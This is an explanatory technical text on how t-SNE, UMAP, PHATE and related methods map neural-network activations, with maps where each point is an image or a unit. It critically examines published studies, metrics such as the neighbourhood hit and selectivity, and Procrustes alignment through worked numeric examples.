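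Perplexity can determine how many clusters appear. Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, re-examined a published t-SNE map of 24,985 cells from Hydra, a small freshwater animal. At the original perplexity of 40, one type of neuron formed two separate clusters, although their gene activity was hardly distinguishable. At a perplexity of 230, the two clusters merged. That perplexity is close to the 250 given by a rule of thumb that Xia and colleagues quote from Kobak and Berens, which is to divide the number of points by 100. By this rule, the Meyes matrix would need a perplexity of about 100 for its images and 173 for its units, well above the 5 to 50 that van der Maaten and Hinton give as typical. The rule is only approximate. For another dataset, of 62,167 cells, it gives 622, but Xia and colleagues chose 750.

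### UMAP's neighbour graph

UMAP first builds a graph in which weighted edges join each point to its *k* nearest neighbours, where *k* is set by n_neighbors. UMAP can use any measure of distance, so a researcher can supply the correlation distance between units directly.

The weight of the edge from *i* to a neighbour *j* is

*w*(*i*→*j*) = exp(−(*d*ᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always gets a weight of 1. As in t-SNE, σᵢ differs from point to point. UMAP chooses it so that the weights from *i* add up to log₂(*k*), a target that McInnes and colleagues selected by experiment.

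Suppose a point has three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the smallest distance leaves 0, 1 and 2. If *x* stands for exp(−1/σ), the three weights are 1, *x* and *x*², and they must add up to log₂(3), which is about 1.585:

1 + *x* + *x*² = 1.585

The positive solution is *x* = 0.41, which corresponds to σ = 1.13. The weights are therefore 1, 0.41 and 0.17.

If the neighbours are ten times farther away, at distances 10, 20 and 30, subtracting the smallest distance leaves 0, 10 and 20, and a σ of 11.3 gives exactly the same weights as before. On a unit-level map, a tight cluster of units with almost identical responses can therefore look much like a loose cluster of units that are only roughly similar. t-SNE has the same property, since a width of 1 for the near neighbours and 10 for the far ones gives the same probabilities.

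UMAP assumes that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface, called a manifold, and that apparent differences in density come from measuring distance on the wrong scale. It rescales distances to correct for this. There is no particular reason to expect activations to satisfy this assumption, so a cluster's size on the map is poor evidence of how similar its members are. The original distances in the activation matrix are better evidence.

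The weights in the two directions usually differ, because *i* can be one of *j*'s nearest neighbours without the reverse being true. UMAP combines them into a single weight:

*v*ᵢⱼ = *w*(*i*→*j*) + *w*(*j*→*i*) − *w*(*i*→*j*) × *w*(*j*→*i*)

Weights of 0.41 and 0.17 combine to 0.51. If either weight is 1, the result is 1, so every point keeps at least one full-strength edge. Even a unit that resembles no other has a strong link to its nearest neighbor.

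### Placing the points

A second curve converts distances on the map into similarities between 0 and 1:

*w*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + *a*‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖²ᵇ)

UMAP fits the constants *a* and *b* (unrelated to the units *a* and *b*) to a simpler curve that stays at 1 up to the distance set by min_dist and then decays exponentially. McInnes and colleagues report *a* ≈ 1.929 and *b* ≈ 0.7915 for their software's default settings at the time. With these values, the similarity is 0.95 at a distance of 0.1, 0.34 at a distance of 1 and 0.08 at a distance of 3. Setting both constants to 1 gives the t-SNE kernel.

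UMAP's stated aim is to make the similarities on the map match the weights in the graph by minimising their cross-entropy. Leaving out terms that don't depend on the map, this is

−Σ [*v*ᵢⱼ log *w*ᵢⱼ + (1 − *v*ᵢⱼ) log(1 − *w*ᵢⱼ)]

The first term decreases when connected points move together, and the second decreases when unconnected points move apart. The number of unconnected pairs is enormous, so UMAP samples them:

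1. Select an edge with a probability equal to its weight and pull the points at its ends together.
2. Draw a few other points at random and push one end of the edge away from each of them.
3. Repeat this for all edges many times, with smaller and smaller steps.

The second step, negative sampling, treats randomly drawn points as non-neighbours without checking that they are. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (2021), a tutorial, explains that this hardly matters in a large dataset. For a unit with 15 neighbours among 17,280 units, the chance of drawing one of them is less than 1 in 1,000.

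Negative sampling also makes UMAP fast because it avoids summing over all pairs of points. McInnes and colleagues found that UMAP took 87 seconds on the 70,000 images of MNIST, while a widely used version of t-SNE took 1,450 seconds.

### What the optimisation does in practice

This shortcut changes the map as well as the running time. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, calculated the average effect of the random steps and found that they don't minimise the stated cross-entropy. In the formula, a pair of unconnected points repels with a weight of 1. With sampling, the average weight is only

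(*d*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ)*m* / 2*n*

where *m* is the number of random points per edge, *n* is the total number of points and *d*ᵢ is the sum of all edge weights at *i*, typically close to log₂(*k*). For a map of 17,280 units with *k* = 15 and *m* = 5, this comes to about 0.001. The repulsion is roughly a thousand times weaker than the formula implies.

Damrich and Hamprecht demonstrated the effect on 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring. The data already had two dimensions, so UMAP had nothing to reduce, and the points started in their correct positions. UMAP still narrowed the band of points almost to a thin line. The result scored about 70,200 on the stated formula, where lower is better. This was worse than the 63,000 for a layout in which all points are extremely far apart.

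The low score for that useless layout suggests why weak repulsion helps. Each unit in the example attracts about 15 others, but with repulsion at full strength it would repel more than 17,000. *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020) describes a version of UMAP without negative sampling, which needed a repulsion setting far below 1 to match the size of ordinary UMAP maps of MNIST. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) likewise reports that optimising the full formula causes too much repulsion. Damrich and Hamprecht conclude that UMAP works well because sampling happens to balance attraction and repulsion.

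They also tested how much the edge weights matter. On data from the worm *C. elegans*, they inverted the non-zero weights, so that the strongest edges became the weakest, and the map came out similar. This suggests that weights such as 1, 0.41 and 0.17 have little influence, and that UMAP mainly uses the list of which points are neighbours. The conclusion about tight and loose clusters still holds, because multiplying all distances by ten doesn't change that list.

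The distance measure is therefore crucial for a unit-level map, because it determines which units are neighbours. The thin shapes that UMAP often produces matter less. In the same worm data, one type of cell formed almost a line under UMAP but spread in two dimensions under PCA.

### n_neighbors and min_dist

Raising n_neighbors shows broader structure but blurs fine detail, so the setting limits the size of the groups of units that can appear. If 40 units share a function and n_neighbors is 5, the graph may break them into several pieces. If only 4 units share a function and n_neighbors is 50, each of them has edges to at least 47 units outside the group.

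Using few neighbours can also make noise look structured. McInnes and colleagues sampled points evenly from a solid cube, which contains no clusters, and found apparent structure on the maps made with few neighbours. They also advise care with fewer than 500 points, because UMAP's approximations can then give poor results. A map of one layer's units can easily have fewer points than that. If each kernel is one point, the first convolutional layer of the Meyes network has only 64.

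UMAP's min_dist setting controls how tightly points can pack together on the map. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) notes that the constants derived from this setting determine the map's density. McInnes and colleagues regard min_dist as essentially aesthetic, and it has no effect on the neighbour graph, but it can change what a viewer, or a clustering algorithm applied to the map, identifies as a cluster.

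Current versions of the standard UMAP software default to 15 neighbours and a min_dist of 0.1. Fifteen is a small neighbourhood among 17,280 units. If each position in a convolutional layer is a separate unit, as it apparently was in the Meyes matrix, many of a unit's neighbours may be the same kernel at nearby positions.

### Starting positions and random seeds

t-SNE and UMAP both improve an initial layout step by step, and the result can depend on that initial layout. The original t-SNE starts from random positions. UMAP normally starts from a spectral layout, which it calculates from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the neighbour graph. This layout already places well-connected parts of the graph near each other, and McInnes and colleagues report that using it makes the algorithm faster and more stable.

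The starting layout may also explain an advantage that many users attribute to UMAP. McInnes and colleagues argued that UMAP captures more of the large-scale arrangement of clusters than t-SNE does. According to Damrich and Hamprecht, Kobak and Linderman traced this difference to the starting layout and showed that t-SNE also captures more of the arrangement when it starts from a similarly informative one. Comparing the two methods is therefore fair only if both start the same way.

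Random choices affect UMAP's result even when the starting layout is fixed. UMAP samples edges and random points, and its search for neighbours is approximate. A random seed, the number that initialises the random number generator, determines these choices. Each step uses positions that earlier steps have changed, so the order of the steps affects the result too.

In *ibUMAP*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran UMAP five times without a fixed seed on protein measurements from 56,962 cells, then applied the same clustering algorithm to each map. The maps looked alike, with a median correlation of 0.94 between the distances in any two of them. Yet for a typical pair of runs, about 21% of the cells changed cluster, and the number of clusters ranged from 37 to 45. Their own variant of UMAP, which moves all points at the same time, raised the correlation to 0.999, but 22% of the cells still changed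 cluster. Two maps can therefore have almost the same overall shape but different group memberships, which are what matter for identifying functional groups of units.

With a fixed seed, all five runs were identical, but the standard software took about three times as long because it had to run on a single processor core. A fixed seed lets others reproduce a map on the same setup, but the groups may still depend on that seed. Running UMAP with several seeds and reporting which units stay together is more informative than publishing one reproducible map.

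### Why the axes have no meaning

In PCA, the horizontal axis is the direction of greatest variation. The axis's column of *V* lists the weight of every unit, so a researcher can look up which units place an image on the right. Only the sign is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of a column of *U* and the matching column of *V* leaves *M* unchanged. Two programs can therefore produce mirrored versions of the same PCA map.

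t-SNE and UMAP have no such weights. Their formulas contain the positions *y* only through the distances between them, and turning, flipping or shifting the whole map leaves every distance the same. All these versions are equally good solutions, and the starting positions and random steps determine which one appears. A unit at the top of a UMAP map has nothing in particular in common with a unit at the top of another UMAP map, and "left" and "right" don't stand for low and high values of anything.

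McInnes and colleagues compare maps using Procrustes alignment, which shifts, rotates and scales one map to fit the other as closely as possible. They then measure how far apart the matching points remain. Using a dataset of a million cells, they compared maps of random subsets with a map of the full data and found that UMAP was considerably more stable than t-SNE. Procrustes alignment removes differences in orientation, but it can't correct for clusters that have swapped places.

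PCA can place images and units on the same axes, as in the example where *a*, *b* and the images that activate them all lie in one direction. With t-SNE or UMAP, the image map and the unit map come from separate runs, one on the rows of the matrix and one on its columns. A cluster of units on the left of one map therefore doesn't necessarily respond to the images clustered on the left of the other. Finding which images those units respond to requires checking the activations.

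## Maps in which each point is an image

Meyes and colleagues used UMAP to draw a separate map of the images for each layer, using only that layer's columns of the activation matrix, and coloured the dots by class. They set min_dist to 0.8 instead of the default 0.1, which spreads out the dots within a cluster.

UMAP places the dots without access to the class labels. If the sevens end up together with no other digits among them, the layer probably responds more similarly to two sevens than to a seven and another digit.

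Classes that overlap on a map are harder to interpret. Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations are (0, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 20) for three images of a seven and (1, 0), (1, 10) and (1, 20) for three images of a zero. The first unit alone separates the classes perfectly, and the next layer could use it to tell them apart. But each seven's nearest neighbour is a zero, at a distance of 1, while the nearest other seven is 10 away, so a map that preserves neighbours would mix the two classes.

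Something similar seems to happen in deep networks. In his doctoral thesis, Wojciech Masarczyk finds that the initial layers make classes linearly separable (a weighted sum and a threshold can tell them apart) and later layers compress the result. Classes that separate on the map only in late layers may therefore have been distinguishable much earlier.

### The neighbourhood hit

Meyes and colleagues score each map with the neighbourhood hit, which measures how often a point's nearest neighbours on the map share its class. They use six neighbours. For *N* points and *k* neighbours, the usual formula is

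NH = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *m*ᵢ / *k*

where *m*ᵢ is the number of point *i*'s *k* nearest neighbours that have the same label as *i*. Both *Visual Cluster Separation Using High-Dimensional Sharpened Dimensionality Reduction* (2021) and *Deep Recursive Embedding for High-Dimensional Data* (2021) average the matching fraction in this way, and the latter describes *k* = 7 as common.

Meyes and colleagues word it differently, as the share of points whose neighbours belong to the same class. Read strictly, this counts a point only if all six neighbours match. A point with five matching neighbours then scores 0, whereas the usual formula gives it 0.83. The difference can be large for a whole map:

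| Probability that a neighbour matches | Usual score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.000001 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The strict scores are calculated as if each neighbour matched independently of the others. On a real map, mismatches tend to concentrate where classes meet, so the actual strict score would usually be higher. Meyes and colleagues probably used the standard formula and described it loosely, but this isn't certain from their wording.

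The first row of the table shows what a random arrangement of ten equally large classes would produce. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization of high dimensional* (2023) gives the general rule that random points in *K* classes score about 1/*K*. A usual score of 0.5 is therefore well above chance with ten classes but at chance with two.

Six neighbours are very few when each class has about 1,000 images. A class could break into ten clusters of 100 images, scattered across the map, and still score close to 1 if no other class mixed with them. Using more neighbours only partly solves this. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization of high dimensional* averages the score over every *k* from 1 to 100, but if a class splits in half, each half has about 500 images, so an image's 100 nearest neighbours can all come from its own half.

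*Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024) adds the silhouette score, which compares a point's distance to its own class with its distance to the nearest other class. It applies both scores to t-SNE maps of hidden layers, each showing 2,000 randomly chosen test images. A split class lowers the silhouette score, but so does distortion of the map's long distances. t-SNE and UMAP don't preserve those distances well.

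### Making layers comparable

Separate UMAP runs can arrange the same clusters differently, so two layers that represent the images similarly could produce maps that look unrelated. Meyes and colleagues dealt with this in two ways.

They first computed a layout from the raw images and used it as the starting position for every layer's map. Only that layer's activations then move the images. This makes the maps easier to compare, but the pixels also influence where the clusters end up. If few edges connect two clusters in the neighbour graph, little constrains their relative position, and they may stay roughly where they started. Clusters that keep their places from layer to layer are therefore only weak evidence that the layers arrange the classes in the same way.

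Meyes and colleagues then aligned each map with the map of the previous layer by Procrustes analysis, using a function from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. Procrustes analysis needs the same points in both maps, which is no problem here because every layer's map shows the same images. Kucynski and Vazquez-Baeza, in *_procrustes.py*, the function's source code, carry out these steps:

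1. **Shift.** Subtract the mean position from each map, so that both have their centre at the origin.
2. **Resize.** Divide each map's coordinates by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that both maps have the same overall size.
3. **Rotate or reflect.** Turn the second map, and mirror it if that helps, to bring its points as close as possible to the matching points of the first.
4. **Rescale.** Multiply the second map by the number that makes the remaining differences smallest.
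5. **Measure.** Add up the squared distances between matching points. The total is the disparity.

SciPy's documentation includes an example with four points that is easy to follow by hand. To keep the numbers simple, the last column halves the second map instead of resizing both:

| Point | First map | Second map | First map, shifted | Second map, shifted | Second map, shifted and halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
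| 1 | (1, 3) | (4, −2) | (−0.25, 1.25) | (0.5, 2.5) | (0.25, 1.25) |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (4, −4) | (−0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (4, −6) | (−0.25, −0.75) | (0.5, −1.5) | (0.25, −0.75) |
| 4 | (2, 1) | (2, −6) | (0.75, −0.75) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−0.75, −0.75) |

Changing the sign of every horizontal coordinate in the last column reproduces the shifted first map exactly. The two maps have the same shape, so the disparity is 0.

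For thousands of points, a singular value decomposition finds the best rotation. Let *A* and *B* be the two maps after the second step, with one row per point. The decomposition is applied to the 2 × 2 matrix *A*ᵀ*B*. Multiplying its outer factors gives the rotation or reflection, and the sum of its two singular values, *s*, gives the scale for the fourth step. The disparity is then 1 − *s*². In the example, *s* is 1. If points 1 and 4 swapped places in the second map, *s* would fall to 0.77 and the disparity would rise to 0.41.

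Alignment doesn't affect the neighbourhood hit, since shifting, turning, mirroring or resizing a whole map leaves every point with the same nearest neighbours. It only helps a viewer follow the classes from one layer to the next. Small movements can still mislead, because Procrustes analysis fits all points at once. If one large cluster moves a long way, the best fit may shift the others slightly even though they kept their positions relative to each other.

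### The intact Kuzushiji-MNIST network

Meyes and colleagues applied this procedure to the layers of the network trained on Kuzushiji-MNIST, and also used the maps as a baseline for maps of damaged versions of the network. In the intact network, the neighbourhood hit generally rises with depth, meaning that more of an image's neighbours belong to its own class. But classes 5 and 8, the syllables *ha* and *re*, remain split into separate clusters even at the output. Classes 3 and 9, *tsu* and *wo*, move closer together in the late layers.

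The split classes probably reflect the writing system. Old Japanese cursive had several quite different shapes for many syllables, and the dataset gives all shapes of a syllable the same label. Training rewards the network for giving the correct output unit the largest value, which doesn't require it to respond identically to every shape.

UMAP may also exaggerate a split at the output. Suppose the network gives two images of class 5 an output of 0.98 for the correct class, and assigns the remaining 0.02 to class 2 for one image and class 6 for the other. Their outputs are only 0.03 apart, while an image that the network confidently assigns to class 8 is about 1.4 away from both. If many images follow each of the two patterns, UMAP can still draw them as two clusters, because it largely ignores how large the distances are.

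For the same reason, the movement of classes 3 and 9 towards each other doesn't show that the network confuses them. Counting how often it mistakes one for the other would test that directly, and measuring the distance between their average activations would show whether the layer really represents them more similarly.

The neighbourhood hit can also be calculated without a map, from distances between the full lists of activations. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2020) did this for ResNet152, a much deeper image classifier, using 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes and 30 neighbours per image. The score was still only 0.10 at layer 142, then rose to 0.72 by the end of the network. In ten other networks, the score also stayed low through many layers and rose sharply near the output.

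Doimo and colleagues found that images gathered first by broad category and only later by individual class, so a low score in the middle of the network didn't mean that the images were unordered. A neighbourhood hit based on broad labels would have started to rise earlier, so the score depends on the labels as well as the layer. The average also hides differences between images. At layer 151, some images had neighbours almost entirely of their own class, while others still had hardly any neighbours of the same class.

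Their results also include a pattern that a flat map can't reproduce. At layer 34, one image was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. Images like this, called "hubs", were mostly simple pictures, such as a blob on a plain background. On a flat map, a point can be among the 30 nearest neighbours of at most 180 others, because the plane around it can be divided into six wedges of 60 degrees. Within a wedge, each point is at least as close to any point nearer the centre as it is to the centre, so at most 30 points per wedge can have the centre among their 30 nearest neighbours. Any flat map of that layer therefore has to lose most of the hub's connections.

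### Activation atlases

Coloured dots show which images a layer treats as similar but not what they have in common. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, replaced the dots with pictures of what the activations represent. They used InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and built each atlas as follows:

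1. Run one million training images through the network and record the activations of one layer at one randomly chosen position in each image.
2. Reduce these lists of activations, which can have 512 numbers each, to two dimensions with UMAP.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the activations in each cell.
4. Start from an image and adjust it repeatedly until it produces activations similar to the cell's average, then draw the result in the cell.

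Each point in an atlas is one patch of an image, described by one activation per kernel, without averaging over the whole image.

Carter and colleagues also labelled each cell with the class it most supports. To estimate how much a patch contributes to a class, they multiplied each unit's activation by the rate at which the class's score rises with that activation, then added the products. The estimate is only approximate in earlier layers, where the effect of an activation depends on the rest of the image.

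In a middle layer, the atlas had regions for animal heads, fur, legs and feet, bare ground, and water, many of them shared by several classes. Sand and water were in separate regions that both supported the class "sandbar", while in the last layer before the output, a single cell combined them. Windows, cranes and water in a middle layer similarly supported "fireboat", and the cells with windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly.

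Carter and colleagues used some of these observations to predict the network's mistakes. One cell that supported "great white shark" looked partly like the red stitching on a baseball, so they pasted a baseball into a picture of a grey whale, and the network changed its answer to great white shark. They tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each and compared them with patches of random noise. The chosen patches produced the predicted wrong class in about two out of five cases, or one in two if they could pick the best corner and size. This is better evidence than the appearance of the atlas alone. However, they selected the patches by hand, tested only one network and found that some comparisons between classes yielded no working patch.

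Averaging can create activations that never occurred. If one patch in a cell has activations (2, 0) and another has (0, 2), the picture represents (1, 1), which neither patch produced. Carter and colleagues warn that a poor choice of grid size can hide important features in this way. They also tried grouping activations with clustering algorithms such as *k*-means, which divides points among a fixed number of centres, but judged the resulting pictures less interpretable. This judgement is about the pictures and doesn't show that the grid cells are better groups.

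The atlases are not aligned between layers, unlike the maps of Meyes and colleagues, so similar features appear in unrelated places. Carter and colleagues add that it is hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks.

### From images back to units

An image-level map depends only on distances between rows of the matrix, and very different units can produce the same distances. For example, two invented layers respond to sevens and zeros as follows:

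| Layer | Activations on a seven | Activations on a zero | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| Second | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |

Both layers give the same image-level map, with all sevens at one point and all zeros at another. But in the first layer, two units respond to sevens and two to zeros, while in the second, one unit responds to sevens and the other three never respond. Doimo and colleagues note that rotating the activation space doesn't change their score. Since a rotation replaces every unit with a weighted mixture of units, we can't tell from the score what any individual unit does.

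Meyes and colleagues found the same limitation in their trained networks. Classes that were close together on the image-level map didn't necessarily produce similar patterns among the units, and how well a class separated from the others didn't predict how much of the network's capacity it used.

An image-level map can still help a researcher examine a group of units that another method has proposed. The researcher draws the map from the columns of that group alone and compares its neighbourhood hit with the scores of random sets of the same size from the same layer. If 40 proposed units separate the sevens much better than random sets of 40 do, the group carries unusually clear information about sevens. But the network may not use that information. In the invented network with units A, B and C, a map drawn from B alone would separate sevens from zeros perfectly, even though B has no effect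 on the output.

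## Maps in which each point is a unit

Reducing the columns of the activation matrix instead of its rows gives a map with one point for each unit. In 2016, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues published what they believed were the first such maps for artificial neurons in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*. They had already mapped images with t-SNE, but those maps couldn't show which neurons in a layer help distinguish which classes.

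### Mapping units by correlation

Rauber and colleagues trained convolutional networks on several datasets, including MNIST and SVHN, a collection of colour photographs of house numbers. They recorded the 512 units of the last hidden layer on 2,000 test images and defined the distance between units *i* and *j* as

*d*ᵢⱼ = 1 − |*r*ᵢⱼ|

where *r*ᵢⱼ is the Pearson correlation between their activations. The absolute value puts units with exactly opposite responses at distance zero, even though they may never be active together.

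To turn the distances into a map, they used multidimensional scaling (MDS), which chooses positions *y* that minimise

Σ (*d*ᵢⱼ − ‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖)²

over all pairs of units. Unlike t-SNE, MDS tries to reproduce long distances as well as short ones, but a flat map can't match them all, so some unrelated units may still end up close together. Rauber and colleagues preferred MDS partly because, in preliminary experiments, it gave more coherent arrangements of units that distinguish the same class. This choice slightly favours the result they went on to report.

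The MNIST map showed no clear pattern apart from some poorly defined clusters. Each unit was then coloured by how well it distinguishes eights from other digits. The scores came from extremely randomised trees, a method that builds many decision trees from partly random thresholds and gives higher scores to the units whose thresholds best separate the classes. The units with high scores for eights were all close together in the trained network, but were scattered over the map in the same network before training. The other nine digits gave similar results.

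Some of this follows from the distance measure. Suppose ρᵢ is the correlation between unit *i* and a label that is 1 for eights and 0 for everything else. For any two units,

*r*ᵢⱼ ≥ ρᵢρⱼ − √[(1 − ρᵢ²)(1 − ρⱼ²)]

If both units have a correlation of 0.9 with the label, their correlation with each other is at least 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62, so they are at most 0.38 apart. If both have a correlation of 0.5 with the label, they can be uncorrelated with each other. Units that follow the same class closely therefore have to be neighbours, however the network uses them. The comparison with the untrained network still suggests that training produces many units that follow a class closely.

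For SVHN, Rauber and colleagues coloured each unit by the class for which it scored highest, with stronger colours for higher scores. The colours formed compact clusters, and the researchers concluded that the units could almost be partitioned into groups with related roles. However, they scaled the scores separately for each class, so a strongly coloured unit may distinguish its class well only compared with other units.

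They also examined unit 460, which the map associated with the digit 3. On the image-level map of the same layer, every class formed two clusters, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and one of light digits on dark backgrounds. When they coloured the images by the activation of unit 460, only the threes on light backgrounds stood out. An image of a 5 also activated the unit strongly, and it resembled a 3.

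*In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (Minch, 2023) repeated the procedure with the same distance measure, datasets and network designs. The SVHN units again formed compact clusters by class, and the MNIST maps were the clearest. This makes the result more credible for these networks but doesn't show that it holds for others.

### One layout, several colourings

Meyes and colleagues used UMAP to map all 17,280 units of each network at once, instead of the units of one layer. They tried other values for the number of neighbours and the minimum distance, saw no significant visual improvement, and kept the defaults. They then coloured the units in several ways without changing their positions.

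One version of the map shows only which layer each unit belongs to. Another adds each unit's response to a single image. For the Fashion-MNIST network, Meyes and colleagues used one picture of class 1 (trousers) and one of class 2 (pullovers), and gave units with higher activations stronger colours. The two pictures activated different clusters, which the researchers took as a sign that different sets of neurons represent the two classes. One picture per class is weak evidence for this, because two pictures of trousers could also activate different clusters. Averaging activations over all images of each class would separate the effect of the class from that of the particular picture.

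A third version shows activational selectivity, a measure taken from earlier work by Ari Morcos and others. For each unit, it compares the class with the highest mean activation, μₘₐₓ, with the mean over all other classes, μₑₗₛₑ:

AS = (μₘₐₓ − μₑₗₛₑ) / (μₘₐₓ + μₑₗₛₑ)

The score is 0 if a ReLU unit responds equally to all classes on average, and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit with a mean of 0.9 for trousers and 0.1 for the other classes scores (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. A unit with means of 0.009 and 0.001 also scores 0.8, because scaling both means by the same factor doesn't change the score.

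Five invented units show what else the score leaves out:

| Unit | Mean for trousers | Mean for dresses | Mean for each of the other eight classes | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Weak | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.80 |
| Two classes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0125 | 0.80 |
| Always active | 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0.01 |
| Single image | 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The unit for two classes responds almost as strongly to dresses as to trousers, but averaging dresses with eight classes that hardly activate it hides this. The last unit has an activation of 0.01 for one of about 1,000 pictures of trousers and 0 for every other picture. It gets the highest possible score although it is almost useless for recognising trousers.

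In the selectivity maps, Meyes and colleagues coloured the units most selective for one class and left all others grey. They found distinct clusters for every class, with some regions shared between classes. These clusters differed from those active for the example pictures, so the units most selective for a class aren't necessarily the most active when the network receives an image of that class.

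For example, the invented unit that is always active would be bright on the map of responses to a picture of trousers but almost colourless on the map of selectivity. The weak unit would be nearly invisible on the first map but as bright as the strong unit on the second. The strong and weak units might also be far apart, because Meyes and colleagues appear to have based the layout on raw activations, which depend on strength.

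Meyes and colleagues also found that more than twice as many units were most selective for trousers as for pullovers. This comparison counts each unit towards its highest-scoring class, even if the top two scores are as close as 5 and 4.9. If the 17,280 columns break down as the architecture suggests, it also counts each position of a kernel as a separate unit, so one kernel in the first layer can add as many as 196 units to a class's total.

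The large share of first-layer units may also explain the team's surprising conclusion that early layers represent some features specific to one class. Researchers usually expect early layers to detect general features such as edges. But a unit at a fixed position can prefer a class without detecting anything specific to it. A pixel near the side of the picture is bright more often for pullovers, which have sleeves, than for trousers, so even the raw pixels would have preferred classes. A first-layer unit receiving a small patch of pixels could have the same preference. Averaging each kernel's output over all positions before calculating selectivity would show how much of the effect comes from location.

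Finally, they coloured the layout by the effect of ablating each unit, which depends on the unit's outgoing connections as well as its response.

### Colouring a map and discovering a group

Colouring a map by class is a narrower test than searching it for groups, because the researcher already knows which property to look for and only checks whether the units that have it lie close together. Rauber and colleagues arranged their units without class labels, so the labels can't have shaped the layout directly. But they calculated both the distances and the colours from the same activations, and the earlier inequality shows that this alone can bring units of the same colour together.

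The colours on the MNIST map showed where the units for eights were. Without the colours, the map had no clear pattern, so a researcher who didn't know the digit classes would probably not have picked out those units as a group.

Class colours can also hide a more accurate description of what a unit responds to. On the SVHN map, unit 460 has the colour for threes, but it responds mainly to threes on light backgrounds. The dataset doesn't label backgrounds, and Rauber and colleagues found this only by looking at the images. A group of units that responded to light backgrounds regardless of the digit would appear as a mixture of ten colours, and a viewer could easily dismiss it as noise.

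To discover a group from the map, a researcher would work in the opposite order, first choosing a cluster from the layout alone, then looking for what its members have in common, and then testing that description on images not used to draw the map. Meyes and colleagues used the same test images for the layout and the colours.

### PHATE

The maps described so far show a network at one moment, usually after training. To follow units throughout training, Gigante and colleagues based their method on PHATE, which Kevin Moon and others developed for biological data. *Harnessing population diversity*, which discusses such methods for brain imaging and genetic data, contrasts PHATE, which takes into account long-range connections as well as neighbourhoods, with t-SNE and UMAP.

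PHATE imagines a walker that jumps at random from one point to another, usually to a similar one:

1. **Similarities.** Convert the distance between every two points into a similarity that falls off quickly, with a scale that adapts to how crowded each point's surroundings are.
2. **Probabilities.** Divide each point's similarities by their total. The results are the probabilities of jumping from that point to each of the others, or of staying put, and form a matrix *P*.
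3. **Diffusion.** Multiply *P* by itself to get *P*ᵗ, which contains the probabilities after *t* jumps. PHATE selects *t* automatically.
4. **Distance.** Take the logarithm of every probability and measure the Euclidean distance between two points' lists of logarithms.
5. **Map.** Use MDS to place the points so that distances on the map match these new distances.

The third step connects points that have no direct link. Suppose units 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.5, as do units 2 and 3, while units 1 and 3 have a similarity of 0. Each unit's similarity to itself is 1. From unit 1, the walker moves to unit 2 with probability 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3. From unit 2, it moves to unit 3 with probability 0.5 / 2 = 1/4. The probability of getting from unit 1 to unit 3 is zero in one jump, but 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 in two.

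In symbols, the distance in the fourth step is

Φ(*i*, *j*) = ‖log *P*ᵗ(*i*) − log *P*ᵗ(*j*)‖

where *P*ᵗ(*i*) is the list of probabilities for a walker that starts at *i*. The logarithm matters because most points are far away and have tiny probabilities. If the walker reaches a nearby point with probability 0.5 from *i* and 0.4 from *j*, the difference is 0.1. If it reaches a distant point with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001, the difference is only about 0.01, even though one is a hundred times the other. With natural logarithms, the differences become 0.22 and 4.6, so distant points have a strong influence on the map.

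### Following units through training

Gigante and colleagues call their extension Multislice PHATE, or M-PHATE. It plots every unit once for each epoch, which is one pass through the training images. For their first example, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 64 units on MNIST for 300 epochs, until it reached 96% accuracy on images not used for training. The map of its 192 hidden units therefore has 57,600 points.

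M-PHATE changes how PHATE calculates similarities, using two kinds of link. Within an epoch, the similarity between two units is

exp(−(*d* / σ)⁵)

where *d* is the distance between their z-scored activations and σ is the distance from the unit to its second-nearest neighbour. The fifth power makes the cut-off sharp. A unit at distance σ has a similarity of 0.37, but one at 1.5σ has only 0.0005, so each unit has strong links to very few others.

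Between epochs, a unit is linked only to itself. The similarity is exp(−*d*² / ε²), where *d* is now the distance between the unit's activations at the two epochs and ε is the same for all units and epochs. If a unit's response changes quickly, its links to its earlier versions are weak and its path on the map has large jumps. Two different units at different epochs have a similarity of zero, but the walker can still get from one to the other by changing epoch and then unit.

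On the MNIST map, the points followed the order of training, with large jumps in the early epochs and smaller ones later. As training progressed, units most active for the same digit began to gather. Units from different layers often ended up together, which supports comparing them in one map. The colours for the digits were again added afterwards, so this result has the same limits as the maps coloured by class.

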